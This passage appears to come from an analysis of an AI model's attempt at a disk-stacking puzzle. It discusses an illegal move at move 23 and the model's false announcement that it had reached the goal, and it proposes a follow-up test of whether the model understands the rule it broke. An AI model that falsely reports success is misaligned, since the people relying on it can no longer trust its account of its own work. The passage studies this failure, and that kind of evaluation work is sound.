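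Move 23 could be a lapse, since a person who had lost track of the disks might also make an illegal move. The false announcement that followed is harder to explain as a lapse, because anyone trying to reach the goal would want to know whether they had reached it. A further test would be to show the model the position before move 23 and ask whether disk 5 may go on disk 3. If it said no and could explain why, it would have understood the rule it broke.
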